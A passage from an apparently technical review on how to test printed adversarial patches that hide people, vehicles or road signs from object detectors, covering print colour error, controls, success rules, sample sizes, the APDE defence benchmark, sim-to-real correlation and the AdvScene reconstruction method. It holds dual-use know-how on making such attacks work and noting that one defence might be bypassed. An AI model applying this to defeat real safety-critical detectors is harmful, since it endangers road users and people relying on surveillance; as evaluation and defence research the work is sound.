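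Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and compared each printed colour with the one they had requested. The median difference was 14.4 on the CIEDE2000 scale, where the smallest difference people notice is about 1. On average, the printed colours were 46% less saturated than requested. The team then computed one patch from the measured colours and another from an evenly spaced set of digital colours, with all 17 recorded settings otherwise the same.

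In simulation, over three runs for each set of colours, the printable patch was clearly stronger against three of six models that assign every pixel a class from a fixed list. It was clearly weaker against two of four object detectors and against a model that takes its class from a text prompt. A tester therefore can't correct a digital result for printing by subtracting a standard percentage. The particular colours matter too. Three random palettes with the same number of colours and nearly the same lightness and saturation gave success rates of 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6% against one model, although each rate comes from a single run.

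Using a screen avoids the problem because nothing is printed. Bagley and colleagues can switch patches in exactly the same position, without creases or reprinting. However, a screen doesn't reproduce the colour errors of a real print, and it emits its own light, so it doesn't darken in the shade as paper does. They also left the printability term out of their own patches because a screen doesn't need it. Their results therefore show how well the patterns survive distance, angle and the camera, but not how well they survive printing.

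The protocol should give the patch's size in centimetres, its material and its finish. D'Urso and colleagues report size as a share of the camera image: 14.2% for the large patch at 0.30 metres, 10.7% for the medium one and 6.3% for the small one. These percentages describe how much of the detector's input the patch fills, but another laboratory would need the same camera to reproduce the patch's size from them.

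A physical result is also hard to interpret unless the report names both the target model and the model the attacker used to compute the pattern. The QCar patches were computed with YOLOv5m, but the vehicle runs the smaller YOLOv5n, so this is a transfer attack between closely related models. Yan and colleagues describe a black-box attacker who sees only the final detections, yet their method relies on gradients, which require full access to some model.

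### The object and its surroundings

Bagley and colleagues also filmed real people with two of the patches, but they advise against comparing the scores of matching frames because the poses matched only approximately. Cardboard figures can hold the same pose in every recording, but they are flat and don't walk or turn, and a screen in front of them doesn't wrinkle like a shirt. Patches might therefore rank differently on clothing than in tests with cardboard figures.

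Scale models make aerial tests affordable. An object of length $L$ at distance $d$ covers

$$L_{px} = \frac{fL}{d}$$

pixels, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. With $f = 700$, a five-metre vehicle seen from 40 metres is 87.5 pixels long. A model at 1/24 scale, photographed from 1/24 of the distance, has the same length in the image. Shrestha and colleagues point out that the match doesn't extend to materials, surface finish, the air between camera and vehicle, or the movement of a drone. They also put the decal on the cargo bed of a pickup, although they had designed it for a roof.

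The QCar set-up uses the camera, detector and computer that would operate together in the vehicle. D'Urso and colleagues trained the detector on German traffic signs pasted into backgrounds from that camera, with its lens distortion. This removes a common mismatch between training and test images, but it makes the result specific to one laboratory and one specially trained detector. Tests with a sign less than a metre away also provide little evidence about a full-sized car on a road.

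Before adding any patches, the tester should check that the model recognises the bare object. When Shrestha and colleagues tested a decal on a vehicle, the detector RetinaNet found the vehicle in 23 of 24 clean photographs, but a model that outlines vehicles pixel by pixel met their minimum standard in only 5, so they could not test the decal on it. A few trial photographs at each distance would have revealed the problem in time to change the set-up.

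### Light and camera

Bagley and colleagues kept the laboratory light constant, which makes their comparison fair but limits it to one kind of light. D'Urso and colleagues did not vary the light either. Zheng and colleagues used five light levels and found that attacks became less effective and defences more effective as the light increased. They number the levels from 1 to 5, but a lux reading taken at the patch would let another laboratory set up the same conditions.

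Most phones set exposure and colour balance automatically, so a bright patch might darken the whole photograph, including the person holding it. Shrestha and colleagues took each pair of photographs, with and without the decal, from the same position and within seconds of each other, which kept the sunlight the same. Setting exposure and colour balance manually would also prevent the camera from adjusting to the decal.

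### Positions

The choice of test positions can determine the reported success rate. In the simulated part of the decal study, the success rate against one model was 69.1% from heights of 19 to 30 metres but only 3.6% from 50 to 63 metres. Equal numbers of images from these two ranges would give an overall rate of about 36%, and taking three quarters of the images from the higher range would lower it to 20%.

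Results don't always change smoothly with distance. With the cardboard figures, patches generally became less effective as the camera moved away, but Bagley and colleagues saw large spikes at some distances. Even without a patch, the figures were harder to detect from far away. In the QCar test, confidence in the bare stop sign was 0.71 at 0.38 metres and 0.90 at 0.90 metres. Testers therefore need to compare each patch with the bare object at the same distance.

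The best way to separate the effects is to test every combination of conditions. D’Urso and colleagues did this with five patterns, three sizes, three places on the sign and five distances:

$$5 \times 3 \times 3 \times 5 = 225$$

Recording takes less than an hour at 15 seconds per combination, although changing the patches takes longer. They did not vary the viewing angle, which would have multiplied the work again.

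### Controls

A patch covers part of the object, and any sticker does that. The QCar study shows how much this matters. The table gives the change in the detector's confidence in the stop sign, compared with the bare sign at the same distance:

| Patch size and distance | White square | Black square | Three adversarial patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 0.30 m | +0.02 | 0.00 | −0.13 to −0.22 |
| Medium, 0.30 m | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.28 to −0.34 |
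| Large, 0.30 m | −0.27 | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.36 |
| Large, 0.60 m | −0.06 | −0.15 | −0.04 to −0.11 |
| Large, 0.90 m | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.00 to −0.01 |

At close range, where the large adversarial patches appear most effective, a plain white square causes most of the same drop. From 0.60 metres, at least one plain square causes a larger drop than any of the large adversarial patches. The small patches are better evidence that the pattern matters, because plain squares of that size cause no drop.

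In simulation, Shrestha and colleagues compared each decal with an ordinary cargo marking of the same size. They report "net" success, the decal's success rate minus the marking's. Against the detectors, the marking's success rate was between about a third and nine tenths of the decal's. (The paper gives the lower end as one half, but its table shows 1.1% for the marking and 3.2% for the decal against Faster R-CNN.) The photographs of model vehicles show only bare vehicles and vehicles with the adversarial decal, so if the decal had succeeded, nobody could have told how much of the effect came from its pattern.

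Bagley and colleagues use random noise, which is a stricter control than a plain square because it is colourful and detailed, like the adversarial patch. Testing both controls shows whether the damage comes from covering the object, from busy texture in general, or from the adversarial pattern.

### The success rule and the number of trials

Two patches can have similar average scores but very different success rates. Suppose a detector reports a person whenever its confidence is at least 0.5. In ten photographs without a patch, its confidence is always 0.9. Patch A lowers it to 0.6 every time, so the detector still detects the person in all ten. Patch B leaves it at 0.9 in six photographs and lowers it to 0.2 in the other four. The average confidence is 0.60 with patch A and 0.62 with patch B, but the success rates are 0% and 40%.

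Average confidence is useful because it also shows effects too small to hide the object, but it can't replace the success rate. In the QCar test, the large patches lowered average confidence at 0.30 metres from 0.78 to between 0.42 and 0.46, but whether the vehicle would miss the sign depends on its confidence threshold and on how the confidence varies from frame to frame.

As in REAP, Shrestha and colleagues count only objects that the detector finds without the attack. In their test, a detection must have a confidence of at least 0.50 and an overlap of at least 0.50 with the true box. If the detector finds no objects without the attack, they call the success rate undefined, not zero.

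#### What 21 failures can show

The decal study shows how little a small physical test can establish. It used 24 pairs of photographs taken under three kinds of light. The plan was to calculate the camera's distance using printed markers, but someone had reassembled the marker frame incorrectly, so the study used each vehicle's known length instead. In 21 pairs, the equivalent height fell within the simulated range. The detector found the vehicle in all 21 clean photographs, and the decal never prevented detection.

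Zero successes in 21 attempts doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of 21 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{21}$. The upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/21} \approx 0.133$$

The simulated success rate, 0.121, is below this bound. The photographs are therefore consistent with both a decal that works as well in reality as in simulation and one that never works. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the sample is too small to reveal a gap between simulation and reality, and that about 100 usable pairs would be needed. With no successes in 100 independent pairs, the bound would be 3%.

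The comparison is even less certain because the 21 pairs come from only seven camera positions. If photographs from the same position always gave the same result, there would in effect be only seven trials, and the bound would rise to 35%. The simulated figure is uncertain too. Shrestha and colleagues report a rate of 0.121 for views from nearly overhead, but their main table lists only 0.051 over all viewing angles for RetinaNet, the detector they used on the photographs. At a true rate of 0.051, 21 independent trials would produce no successes about a third of the time.

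They report one success, in a photograph taken from closer than the simulated range, and exclude it from the bound for that reason. The average drop in confidence over the 21 pairs was 0.024, but almost all of it came from one of the seven positions. Without that position, the drop was 0.003.

Repeating a trial is useful only if something changes between repeats. The QCar and the sign stood still during each 15-second recording, so the frames are nearly identical, and averaging them mainly reduces camera noise. Twenty trials at each distance and angle would be more informative if the tester removed and reattached the patch before each one. Even then, if the attack failed in all 20 trials at one position, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate there would be 14%.

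### The record

The record should let another person recalculate the result and find mistakes. While building their setup, Shrestha and colleagues found four software errors that gave plausible but wrong values instead of an error message. In one, the software assumed a field of view instead of reading it from the photograph. In another, it took the decal's size from a settings file instead of from the decal. Such errors are much easier to catch when the record includes the original image files with their camera data, along with a hand-measured patch size and distance.

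A protocol should also require testers to record failed and discarded photographs and the reason for each, because selecting frames from a video after running the detector can inflate the success rate. Testers should write down the rule for choosing frames, such as one every second, before the test.

### APDE and its physical test of defences

Zheng and colleagues presented APDE (Adversarial Patch Defense Evaluation) in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* at ICCV in 2025. The benchmark is mostly digital and covers 11 defences, 13 attacks and 11 object detectors. According to the supplementary material, eight attacks produced one patch for each detector, 88 in total, and the other five contributed six more. Pasting each of the 94 patches into 1,000 photographs from two public collections gave 94,000 images. The 13 attacks include three variants of one published method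 and two of another.

APDE has 56,400 training images and 37,600 test images, whereas APRICOT has no training data. Most of the patches hide people, while a few make a detector report a person who isn't there. The attacker has full access to the detector but, in the main test, doesn't know about the defence.

The table shows average precision (AP) for people, averaged over the 11 detectors, for the nine defences in the main test:

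| Defence | AP with hiding patches | AP on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 92.7% |
| NutNet | 76.5% | 89.4% |
| PAD | 76.1% | 91.4% |
| NAPGuard | 75.9% | 92.7% |
| LGS | 71.6% | 86.6% |
| Adyolo | 63.1% | 92.7% |
| SAC | 60.9% | 92.7% |
| Jedi | 58.9% | 87.9% |
| Zmask | 56.7% | 91.0% |
| DIFFender | 56.2% | 86.6% |

NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard perform almost equally, but NutNet lowers AP on clean images by about three points, and PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, far too slow for a car or a live surveillance camera. The other two defences are "certified", meaning they offer a mathematical guarantee under strict assumptions about the patches. In a separate test with one or two patches per scene, the certified defences scored 68% to 71%, while PAD and NutNet stayed above 80%.

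#### Finding a patch and restoring the detection

APDE shows that judging a defence only by how accurately it finds patches, as some studies do, can be misleading. NAPGuard marks patches most accurately, but attacks succeed least often against NutNet, which is only average at marking them. A defence may cover just enough of a patch to make it harmless, or it may find the whole patch but also cover part of the person. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how well the detector finds people after the defence is applied.

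Zheng and colleagues also found that defences barely help against naturalistic patches, which look like ordinary pictures, such as a dog. SAC changed AP by almost nothing for two such attacks, compared with 12 to 18 points for three others. Earlier researchers attributed this to fine detail, which they thought resembled the surroundings more closely in naturalistic patches. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail and suggest that these patches look unlike the ones in the defences' training data. But the naturalistic patches were also weaker attacks. AP without a defence was 73% and 71%, compared with 34% to 44% for the other three, so a defence had less to restore.

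Retraining three defences on the more varied patches in APDE raised AP by 15.09 points on average. That average includes a 67-point gain, from 4% to 71%, for SAC against a patch that was not in the training data. For the five attacks that were in the training data, the average gain was 9.6 points.

#### Attackers who know the defence

In a further test, the attackers designed their patches to get past each defence. SAC failed easily. PAD remained fairly robust, but this may be partly because the attack on it was weak. According to the supplement, the attackers could not calculate how a change to the patch would affect PAD's output, because its segmentation model blocks that calculation. They only required the patch to resemble its surroundings. A stronger attack might find a way around the blocked calculation.

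#### The 540 photographs

For their physical tests, Zheng and colleagues printed 30 patches and took 540 frames with an iPhone 16 Pro. They varied the light across five levels, the distance between 3, 6 and 9 metres, and the angle from −90° to 90°.

That is an average of 18 frames per patch. Testing a patch at every combination of five light levels, three distances and even just two angles would take 30. Zheng and colleagues don't explain how they assigned the conditions, but they can't have tested every patch in all of them. They could, for example, have used 18 frames to test each patch at three distances and six angles under a single light level. A difference between two light levels could then come from the different patches.

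This makes the reported trends less reliable. AP rose from 60% to 85% as distance increased, so the patches were less effective from farther away. Defences did worst between −30° and 30°, where AP was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. Both trends are plausible, because a patch looks largest in the image when it is close and faces the camera. But without knowing which patches appeared in which conditions, a reader can't tell how much each factor contributed.

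Most defences that did well digitally also did well in the photographs. PAD was the exception, and several other defences overtook it. Its masks show that it found and removed the patches but often mistook people for patches and covered them too, so the detector missed them.

PAD divides the image into regions and looks for one that doesn't seem to belong with its surroundings, without learning from examples of patches. A person standing in a plain room might fit that description, though Zheng and colleagues did not test this explanation. There was an early sign of the problem in the digital test, where PAD often marked large areas of background as patches. Yet it lowered AP on clean digital images by only 1.3 points, so the usual check for side effects would not have predicted the failure. A physical test of a defence should therefore include photographs of people without patches, taken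 in the same place.

### An example protocol

The author assembled the following protocol from the studies above, and nobody has yet tried it as a whole. It compares two printed patches meant to hide people from a detector.

| What to fix | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Compute both patches for the detector under test, and record its exact version | Poor transfer can't be mistaken for a poor print |
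| Print | 40 cm patches on matte card, with a scanned colour chart from the same printer | Shrestha and colleagues found large colour errors |
| Object | Six life-sized cardboard figures with a holder for the card | Pose and placement stay the same, as with Bagley and colleagues |
| Scene | One room with marked positions and trial photographs of the bare figures | Problems with clean detection appear before the test |
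| Light | Two levels, measured in lux at the patch | Light affects attacks and defences, and lux values are repeatable |
| Camera | Tripod, with manual exposure, focus and colour balance | The camera can't react to the patch |
| Positions | 3, 6 and 9 m, each at −30°, 0° and 30° | The distances match those of Zheng and colleagues, and their defences struggled most within these angles |
| Controls | Bare figure, grey card and random-noise card | They separate the effects of covering, texture and pattern |
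| Success rule | The detector finds the bare figure but misses it with the patch, at confidence and overlap thresholds of 0.5 | The patch gets no credit for figures already missed |
| Repeat | A second day with new prints and a rebuilt set-up | The difference between days shows how stable the result is |
| Record | All original photographs, measurements, patch files and detector outputs | Others can check the result or apply a different rule |

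Six figures, two light levels, three distances and three angles make 108 views. Each view needs five photographs: one of the bare figure, one with each of the two control cards and one with each of the two patches. That makes 540 photographs a day. APDE's physical part has as many, but doesn't test every patch in every condition. The tester should leave the camera in place while changing the cards, and change them in random order so that a slow drift in the light doesn't favour one patch. To estimate the effect of printing, the tester can repeat some views with the same patterns on a screen, though a screen also differs from paper in brightness. If the test includes a defence, the tester should also run it on the photographs of bare figures.

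Suppose the detector finds the bare figure in 100 of the 108 views. Of those 100, it misses the figure in 45 with patch A, 30 with patch B and 12 with the noise card. The patches' success rates are 45% and 30%, and subtracting the noise card's 12% gives net rates of 33 and 18 percentage points. The 100 views aren't independent, because they show only six figures, so the tester should also compare the patches figure by figure. If the patches were equally good, one of them would lead on all six figures only about 3% of the time, so if patch A led on all six, that would be fairly good evidence that it is better in this set-up. Estimating how often patch A would hide people in general would take many more figures, and eventually real people.

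## Judging whether fixed conditions cost realism

The example protocol keeps its cardboard figures in one room, at nine positions and two light levels. A reader who wants to know whether a patch would hide people in a street can fairly object that streets are not like that. The objection rests on a general claim that fixing test conditions more strictly makes results easier to compare but less informative about actual use.

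### The argument, premise by premise

The claim rests on four premises:

1. In actual use, light, distance, angle and camera vary, and this variation changes how well an attack works.
2. Researchers can compare attacks only if they fix the conditions.
3. Fixed conditions cover less of the variation than actual use does.
4. A test that covers less of the variation matches actual use less well.

There is good evidence for the first premise. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) tested a printed patch meant to suppress all detections in an indoor scene with seven objects, including a tennis racket and a bottle. The patch still worked when they turned it by up to 40° about two of its axes, but it failed beyond 20° about the third. It also failed when the room became so bright that parts of the image turned plain white.

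The argument is flawed because "fix" changes meaning between the second and third premises. In the second, it means using the same conditions for both patches, which a tester has to do to compare them. There can be many such conditions, including noon, dusk and rain. The third premise is true only if "fixed" means "limited to a few".

A standard can do three separate things. It can align conditions, so that every attack meets the same ones. It can narrow them, for example to a single level of light. And it can replace part of the world with a computer model. The existing tests combine these in different ways:

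| Test | Same conditions for every attack | Range of conditions | What is modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| APRICOT | No | Wide but uneven | Nothing |
| Cardboard figures in a laboratory | Yes | Many positions, one kind of light | Nothing, though a screen replaces the print |
| REAP | Yes | Whatever the street photographs contain | The patch |
| PADetBench | Yes | Ten kinds of weather, five distances | Everything |

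### What each choice costs

Aligning conditions doesn't make any photograph less realistic. Suppose a patch hides a person in 60% of photographs taken in sunlight and 10% of those taken at dusk. One laboratory takes 80% of its photographs in sunlight, and another takes 20%. They report

$$0.8 \cdot 60\% + 0.2 \cdot 10\% = 50\%, \qquad 0.2 \cdot 60\% + 0.8 \cdot 10\% = 20\%$$

for the same patch. If both use the same mix, the gap disappears. If they also publish the rate for each condition, readers can work out the figure for their own surroundings:

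$$\text{ASR}_{use} = \sum_c w_c \cdot \text{ASR}_c$$

where $w_c$ is the share of views in actual use that fall under condition $c$. A security camera at a north-facing door and one in a sunny car park would get different figures from the same test.

Alignment does use up photographs, so that part of the original claim holds. A tester who cared about only one patch could use the example protocol's 540 photographs to cover 540 different views instead of 108. But comparing patches in the same view removes much of the chance variation, so fewer photographs are enough to tell them apart. In a simulator, the extra views take only computing time.

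Narrowing the test conditions can reduce realism, but how much depends on the factor. If dusk halved every patch's success rate, a test in sunlight would overstate all the rates but still rank the patches correctly. The ranking goes wrong when conditions affect patches differently. Suppose one patch succeeds 60% of the time in sunlight and 10% at dusk, while another succeeds 40% of the time in sunlight and 30% at dusk. A test in sunlight would put the first patch ahead by 20 points, although the two tie at 35% in an even mix of conditions. Similarly, the car pattern ASA sharply reduced detection at noon in CARLA but barely reduced it at night.

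Researchers sometimes narrow a test because the real conditions are messy. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) leaves a car park out of its digital tests because the cars stand so close together that their patches interfere with one another. Leaving it out makes the effect of each patch easier to isolate, but the cars an attacker wants to hide may well be parked close together. The same study also widens its test by scoring the patches on the original images and again on the same images with simulated weather, so the two scores can be compared directly.

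A strict protocol can also cover more conditions than an informal one. Bagley and colleagues complain that many physical studies present isolated successes, which don't show where a patch stops working. Their laboratory tests use only one kind of light but cover many distances and angles.

Digital simulation is less realistic for some physical conditions than for others. Schack and colleagues lit their scene with a coloured lamp, then tried to reproduce the effect digitally, using a small neural network to find the best match. In the example they report, the detector's mean average precision was 0.40 under the real lamp but 0.14 in the digital version, so the simulation made the patch look much stronger than it was. Brightness caused a similar mismatch, as the digital patch worked at every level but the printed one failed in very bright light. Changes of size and angle had similar effects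 in both versions, although the patch was somewhat stronger digitally.

These results come from one room, and the network had only 23 training images, so a better model of light might close much of the gap. They do suggest checking colour first, since a simulation that gets the shape of a patch right may still get its colours wrong. REAP's results also changed more with the relighting than with the perspective.

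### What uncontrolled photographs add

Uncontrolled photographs have an advantage over a fixed list of conditions because they include things the designer didn't think of. APRICOT, for example, has bent cards, which a designer could easily forget to include. Its patches also appear in clutter, in odd light and at awkward heights.

However, nobody measured this variation when taking the photographs. APRICOT's viewing angles were judged by eye afterwards, and it has no labels for distance or light, so its users can't tell why a patch failed in a particular photograph.

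The variation is also uneven. Only 1.5% of the photographs are severely angled, and just one of those shows a patch made to fool SSD. Weighting the results to match actual use can't fix this. If a tenth of a camera's views were severely angled, a tenth of the weighted result for SSD patches would depend on that one photograph.

Natural photographs don't necessarily resemble actual use either. A volunteer with a phone stops, chooses a view and takes a picture, while a car's camera records a road sign repeatedly on a single approach, always from the road side. The printing, paper and ordinary places in APRICOT are realistic, but its mix of views reflects the habits of the 20 people who took the photographs.

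Testers can measure the variation without much equipment. For *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, the researchers filmed each actor turning in a circle and took frames at even intervals, so that every side of the body counted about equally. A tester could go further by recording a week of footage from a real camera, drawing views from it at random, and staging those views for each patch. The conditions would then be the same for every patch and close to those of actual use.

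### Checking whether one test predicts another

How much realism a test has lost is partly an empirical question. If its results predict those of a more realistic test, its artificial conditions do little harm. Robotics researchers face the same problem with simulators. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) measures how well a simulator predicts real performance by running the same systems in simulation and in reality and correlating the two sets of scores.

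However, a correlation does not measure whether the scores are at the right level. If a simulator doubled every success rate, the correlation would still be perfect. The simulator would rank the detectors correctly, which is all a user needs to choose the safest one, but it would overstate how often an attack works.

REAP's published results allow both checks. For the three detectors and their adversarially trained versions, Hingun and colleagues report these attack success rates with the 10-inch patch:

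| Detector | Synthetic signs | REAP-S | Rank, synthetic | Rank, REAP-S | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| YOLOF, defended | 73.4% | 12.7% | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Faster R-CNN, defended | 43.9% | 5.1% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| DINO, defended | 22.6% | 0.1% | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The levels are far apart. The average is 59.8% on synthetic signs and 20.7% on REAP-S, a gap of 39 points. For the order, Spearman's rank correlation compares the ranks. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With $n$ detectors and a rank difference $d_i$ for each,

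$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \cdot 10}{6 \cdot 35} \approx 0.71$$

So the order partly stays the same. The same calculation gives 0.77 for the medium patch and 0.66 for the large one. With the large patch, five of the six detectors score between 96% and 100% on synthetic signs, which makes them hard to rank.

Six detectors are very few for comparing the two tests' rankings. If the tests were unrelated, 49 of the 720 possible orders would still agree at least this well, a chance of about 7%.

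Rank correlation also treats all swaps alike. Faster R-CNN and YOLOF swap ranks, but they are only 0.3 points apart on REAP-S, so choosing the wrong one would hardly matter. The swap between undefended DINO and defended YOLOF is more serious, because DINO looks safer by 16.5 points on synthetic signs, but defended YOLOF is safer by 15.3 points on REAP-S.

*SimFoundry* (2026), another robotics study, uses a measure that takes this into account, the mean maximum rank violation. For each system, it finds all the others that the simulator puts in the wrong order relative to it, and takes the largest real gap among them. It then averages these gaps over all systems. With REAP-S in the place of reality, the gaps are 26.5 points for Faster R-CNN and for defended YOLOF, 15.3 for DINO, 0.3 for YOLOF and zero for the other two:

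$$\frac{26.5 + 26.5 + 15.3 + 0.3 + 0 + 0}{6} \approx 11.4 \text{ points}$$

#### The order of the sign classes

Hingun and colleagues also compared the two tests class by class. They found "no clear relationship" and concluded that the order of the classes isn't preserved between the tests. But in their table, Spearman's correlation across the sign classes is about 0.85 for both Faster R-CNN and YOLOF, which suggests otherwise for those two detectors. The same check isn't possible for DINO, which appears in their scatter plot but not in the table.

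Both descriptions are partly true. The synthetic test correctly identifies the hardest signs to attack, such as the upside-down triangle and the large diamond, but it can't distinguish among the easy ones. For Faster R-CNN, six classes have attack success rates above 97% on synthetic signs, yet the same classes range from 26% to 89% on REAP-S. A user could rely on the synthetic test to find the most resistant signs, but not to estimate the risk to the others.

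Neither of these tests is physical, so the calculation shows only how well patches on clean drawings predict patches rendered into photographs.

#### A comparison with real prints

APRICOT offers a small physical check. Across the nine pairings of patches and detectors that Braunegg and colleagues tested, Spearman's correlation between digital and physical results is 0.64 for targeted success and 0.80 for errors with any label. The difference in patch size may distort the ranking of the pairings as well as the individual results. The nine pairings also come from only three groups of patches and three detectors, so they provide less evidence than nine independent results would.

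Robotics has larger checks. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.98 between its simulator and 752 real trials in which robots picked up objects. Such figures hold only for the tasks tested. In *X2Real* (2026), the correlation between simulated and real success rates is 0.96 for general handling tasks but 0.74 for all tasks together. A patch benchmark that predicts real results well for stop signs might likewise fail to do so for clothing.

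*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), which studies models that control robots, points out that ordinary correlation becomes unstable when the systems have similar real scores. That could easily happen when comparing several weak patches. It's safest to report the gap in level, the rank correlation and the size of the worst swaps together.

### AdvScene: a controlled test in a reconstructed scene

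A photograph of a printed patch shows one view of a real place, while a simulator shows any view of an invented one. *AdvScene*, which Xiaoyong Yuan and Lan Zhang of Clemson University published in May 2026, is an attempt to get any view of a real place. It works in four steps:

1. The tester photographs an object and its surroundings from many sides, without a patch. Software turns the photographs into a 3D reconstruction by a method called Gaussian splatting. It represents the scene as a cloud of small, partly transparent coloured blobs and adjusts them until the rendered images match the photographs. It can then render the scene from positions where no camera stood.
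2. The tester picks one photograph, the "anchor view", and computes a patch for it with an existing attack method. The patch doesn't change after that.
3. The software adds the patch to the reconstruction.
4. It renders the scene from many controlled positions, and the tester runs the model on the results.

The third step is difficult because a single picture doesn't determine where the patch is in space. A coloured layer floating in front of a road sign could look right from the anchor view but wrong from any other. The software therefore recolours the blobs that already form the surface and adds small new ones for fine detail. It fits a plane to the visible surface and keeps the new blobs close to it. While adjusting the blobs, it penalises any difference from the patch inside the patch's outline and any change to the scene outside it. It also checks other views of the scene, where only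 the patch should change.

The result is what Yuan and Zhang call the operational envelope, the set of viewing conditions in which the attack succeeds:

$$\mathcal{E} = \{\theta \in \Theta \mid S(\theta) = 1\}$$

Here θ describes the camera's position, direction and zoom, Θ is the set of all conditions in the test, and $S(\theta)$ is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. For attacks that hide an object, the model may miss the object even without a patch, so the reported measure is the attack gain, which is the failure rate with the patch minus the failure rate without it.

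#### The check against real photographs

To test the method, Yuan and Zhang printed patches designed to make an image classifier output a chosen label. They attached them to seven objects: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They took about 305 photographs per scene on average, estimated the camera's position for each one, and rendered the reconstruction from the same position. For comparison, they pasted a transformed flat copy of the patch onto renderings of the clean scene.

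| Distance | Angle | Photographs | AdvScene | Flat overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 63% | 59% | 50% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30% | 32% | 58% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 61% | 64% | 44% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 49% | 53% | 47% |
| 1 to 3 m | Over 45° | 67% | 62% | 56% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 25% | 42% | 14% |
| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20% | 35% | 8% |
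| All | All | 45% | 46% | 52% |

The main result is a consistency of 99.30% for AdvScene and 93.54% for the overlay. Consistency is 100% minus the difference between the two overall success rates, which are 45.26% and 45.96% for AdvScene. This measure is very lenient because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The overlay scores over 93% even though it predicts 60% success in a condition where the real patch almost never works.

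The individual rows differ from the photographs by an average of 6 points for AdvScene and 19 for the overlay. Across the eight conditions, the rank correlation with the photographs is 0.86 for AdvScene and 0.07 for the overlay. AdvScene therefore predicts fairly well the conditions in which this kind of patch works, while the overlay hardly predicts them at all.

Beyond 3 metres, AdvScene overestimates success by 15 to 17 points, and the overlay is closer to the photographs. Yuan and Zhang suspect that small errors in the reconstruction or the camera position matter more when the object fills fewer pixels. They therefore restrict their main conclusions to shorter distances.

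The overlay also seems to be a weak baseline. It reportedly fails because it renders the patch as if it faced the camera. REAP's perspective transform should avoid much of that error. AdvScene outperformed a crude overlay in this comparison, which doesn't establish that it would outperform careful rendering.

Real and rendered patches can have equal success rates even if they succeed in different scenes. If the real patch worked in only half of the photographs and the rendered patch worked only in the renderings of the other half, both rates would be 50% and the consistency would be 100%. Each photograph is paired with a rendering, so counting how often the two results agree would show whether this happened, but the published table gives only the rates.

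The overall physical success rate of 45% means little by itself because it depends on where the photographers stood. The same kind of patch succeeds in about 62% of photographs taken from straight ahead within 3 metres, but in 20% to 25% of those taken from farther away. Some of the differences may also come from the objects photographed. At angles over 45°, success is 0% within a metre but 67% between 1 and 3 metres. Distance alone is unlikely to explain this, and the two groups of photographs probably contain different mixtures of the seven scenes.

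#### The larger experiments

Yuan and Zhang then applied the method to 59 scenes from CO3D, a collection of everyday objects photographed from all around, and 28 street scenes with traffic signs from Waymo, a company that develops self-driving cars. In each scene they varied nine factors one at a time, such as the camera's distance, its height angle and its zoom. With 91 values per factor and three noisy versions of each image, that makes

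$$9 \times 91 \times 3 = 2{,}457$$

images per scene. In the CO3D scenes, attacks that aim for a particular label worked best near the anchor view and faded quickly as the camera moved away. Attacks that only had to cause an error, or to hide the object, worked over a wider range. Tilting the camera sideways made little difference, because the patch keeps its size and shape. In the street scenes, success often fell off faster in one direction than in the other, since a passing car sees a sign from one side only.

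How the patch was computed also mattered. Without Expectation over Transformation, patches had almost no effect away from the anchor view. Simulating small changes, such as rotations of up to 5° and size changes of up to 5%, helped only slightly. Larger changes helped a great deal, but very large ones brought no consistent further gain. Simulated blur and noise helped little on their own, and the terms for printable colours and smoothness barely changed where the patches worked.

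The street results need the most caution. A roadside sign is usually well over 3 metres from a car's camera, which is where the method did worst in the physical check. That check also used a classifier and a chosen label, whereas the street tests used detectors and attacks that hide the sign. Because the factors vary one at a time, the experiments don't show what happens when a sign is both far away and at an angle.

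AdvScene also keeps the lighting from the day the tester took the photographs, so it can't test changes in light, the factor that Schack and colleagues found hardest to reproduce digitally. It doesn't model new shadows, weather, motion blur, printing errors or reflections either, and it works only for flat patches in mostly static scenes. So it replaces less of the real world than CARLA does, but it covers a narrower range of conditions.

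### Tuning to a known test

Even a realistic test can become misleading once its conditions are widely known, because an attacker can optimise a patch for exactly the nine positions in the example protocol. The patch's score would be correct for those positions, but it would no longer indicate how well the patch works between them, for example at 7 metres and 15°. The AdvScene experiments show that the simulated range strongly affects where a patch works.

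Nobody has to do this on purpose. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a patch, all with a true success rate of 40%, on 100 independent views. Chance alone gives each measured rate a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \cdot 0.6}{100}} \approx 4.9 \text{ points}$$

If chance affects each version separately, the best of the 20 will score about 49% on average. A team that publishes only that version reports a score that luck has raised by about nine points. The same inflation occurs across a field when many teams use one benchmark and only those with the highest scores publish.

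Defences can adapt to the known attacks in the same way, for example by learning to spot APRICOT's bright, busy patches. REAP trained its defended detectors on patches made with DPatch, the attack behind most of its test results.

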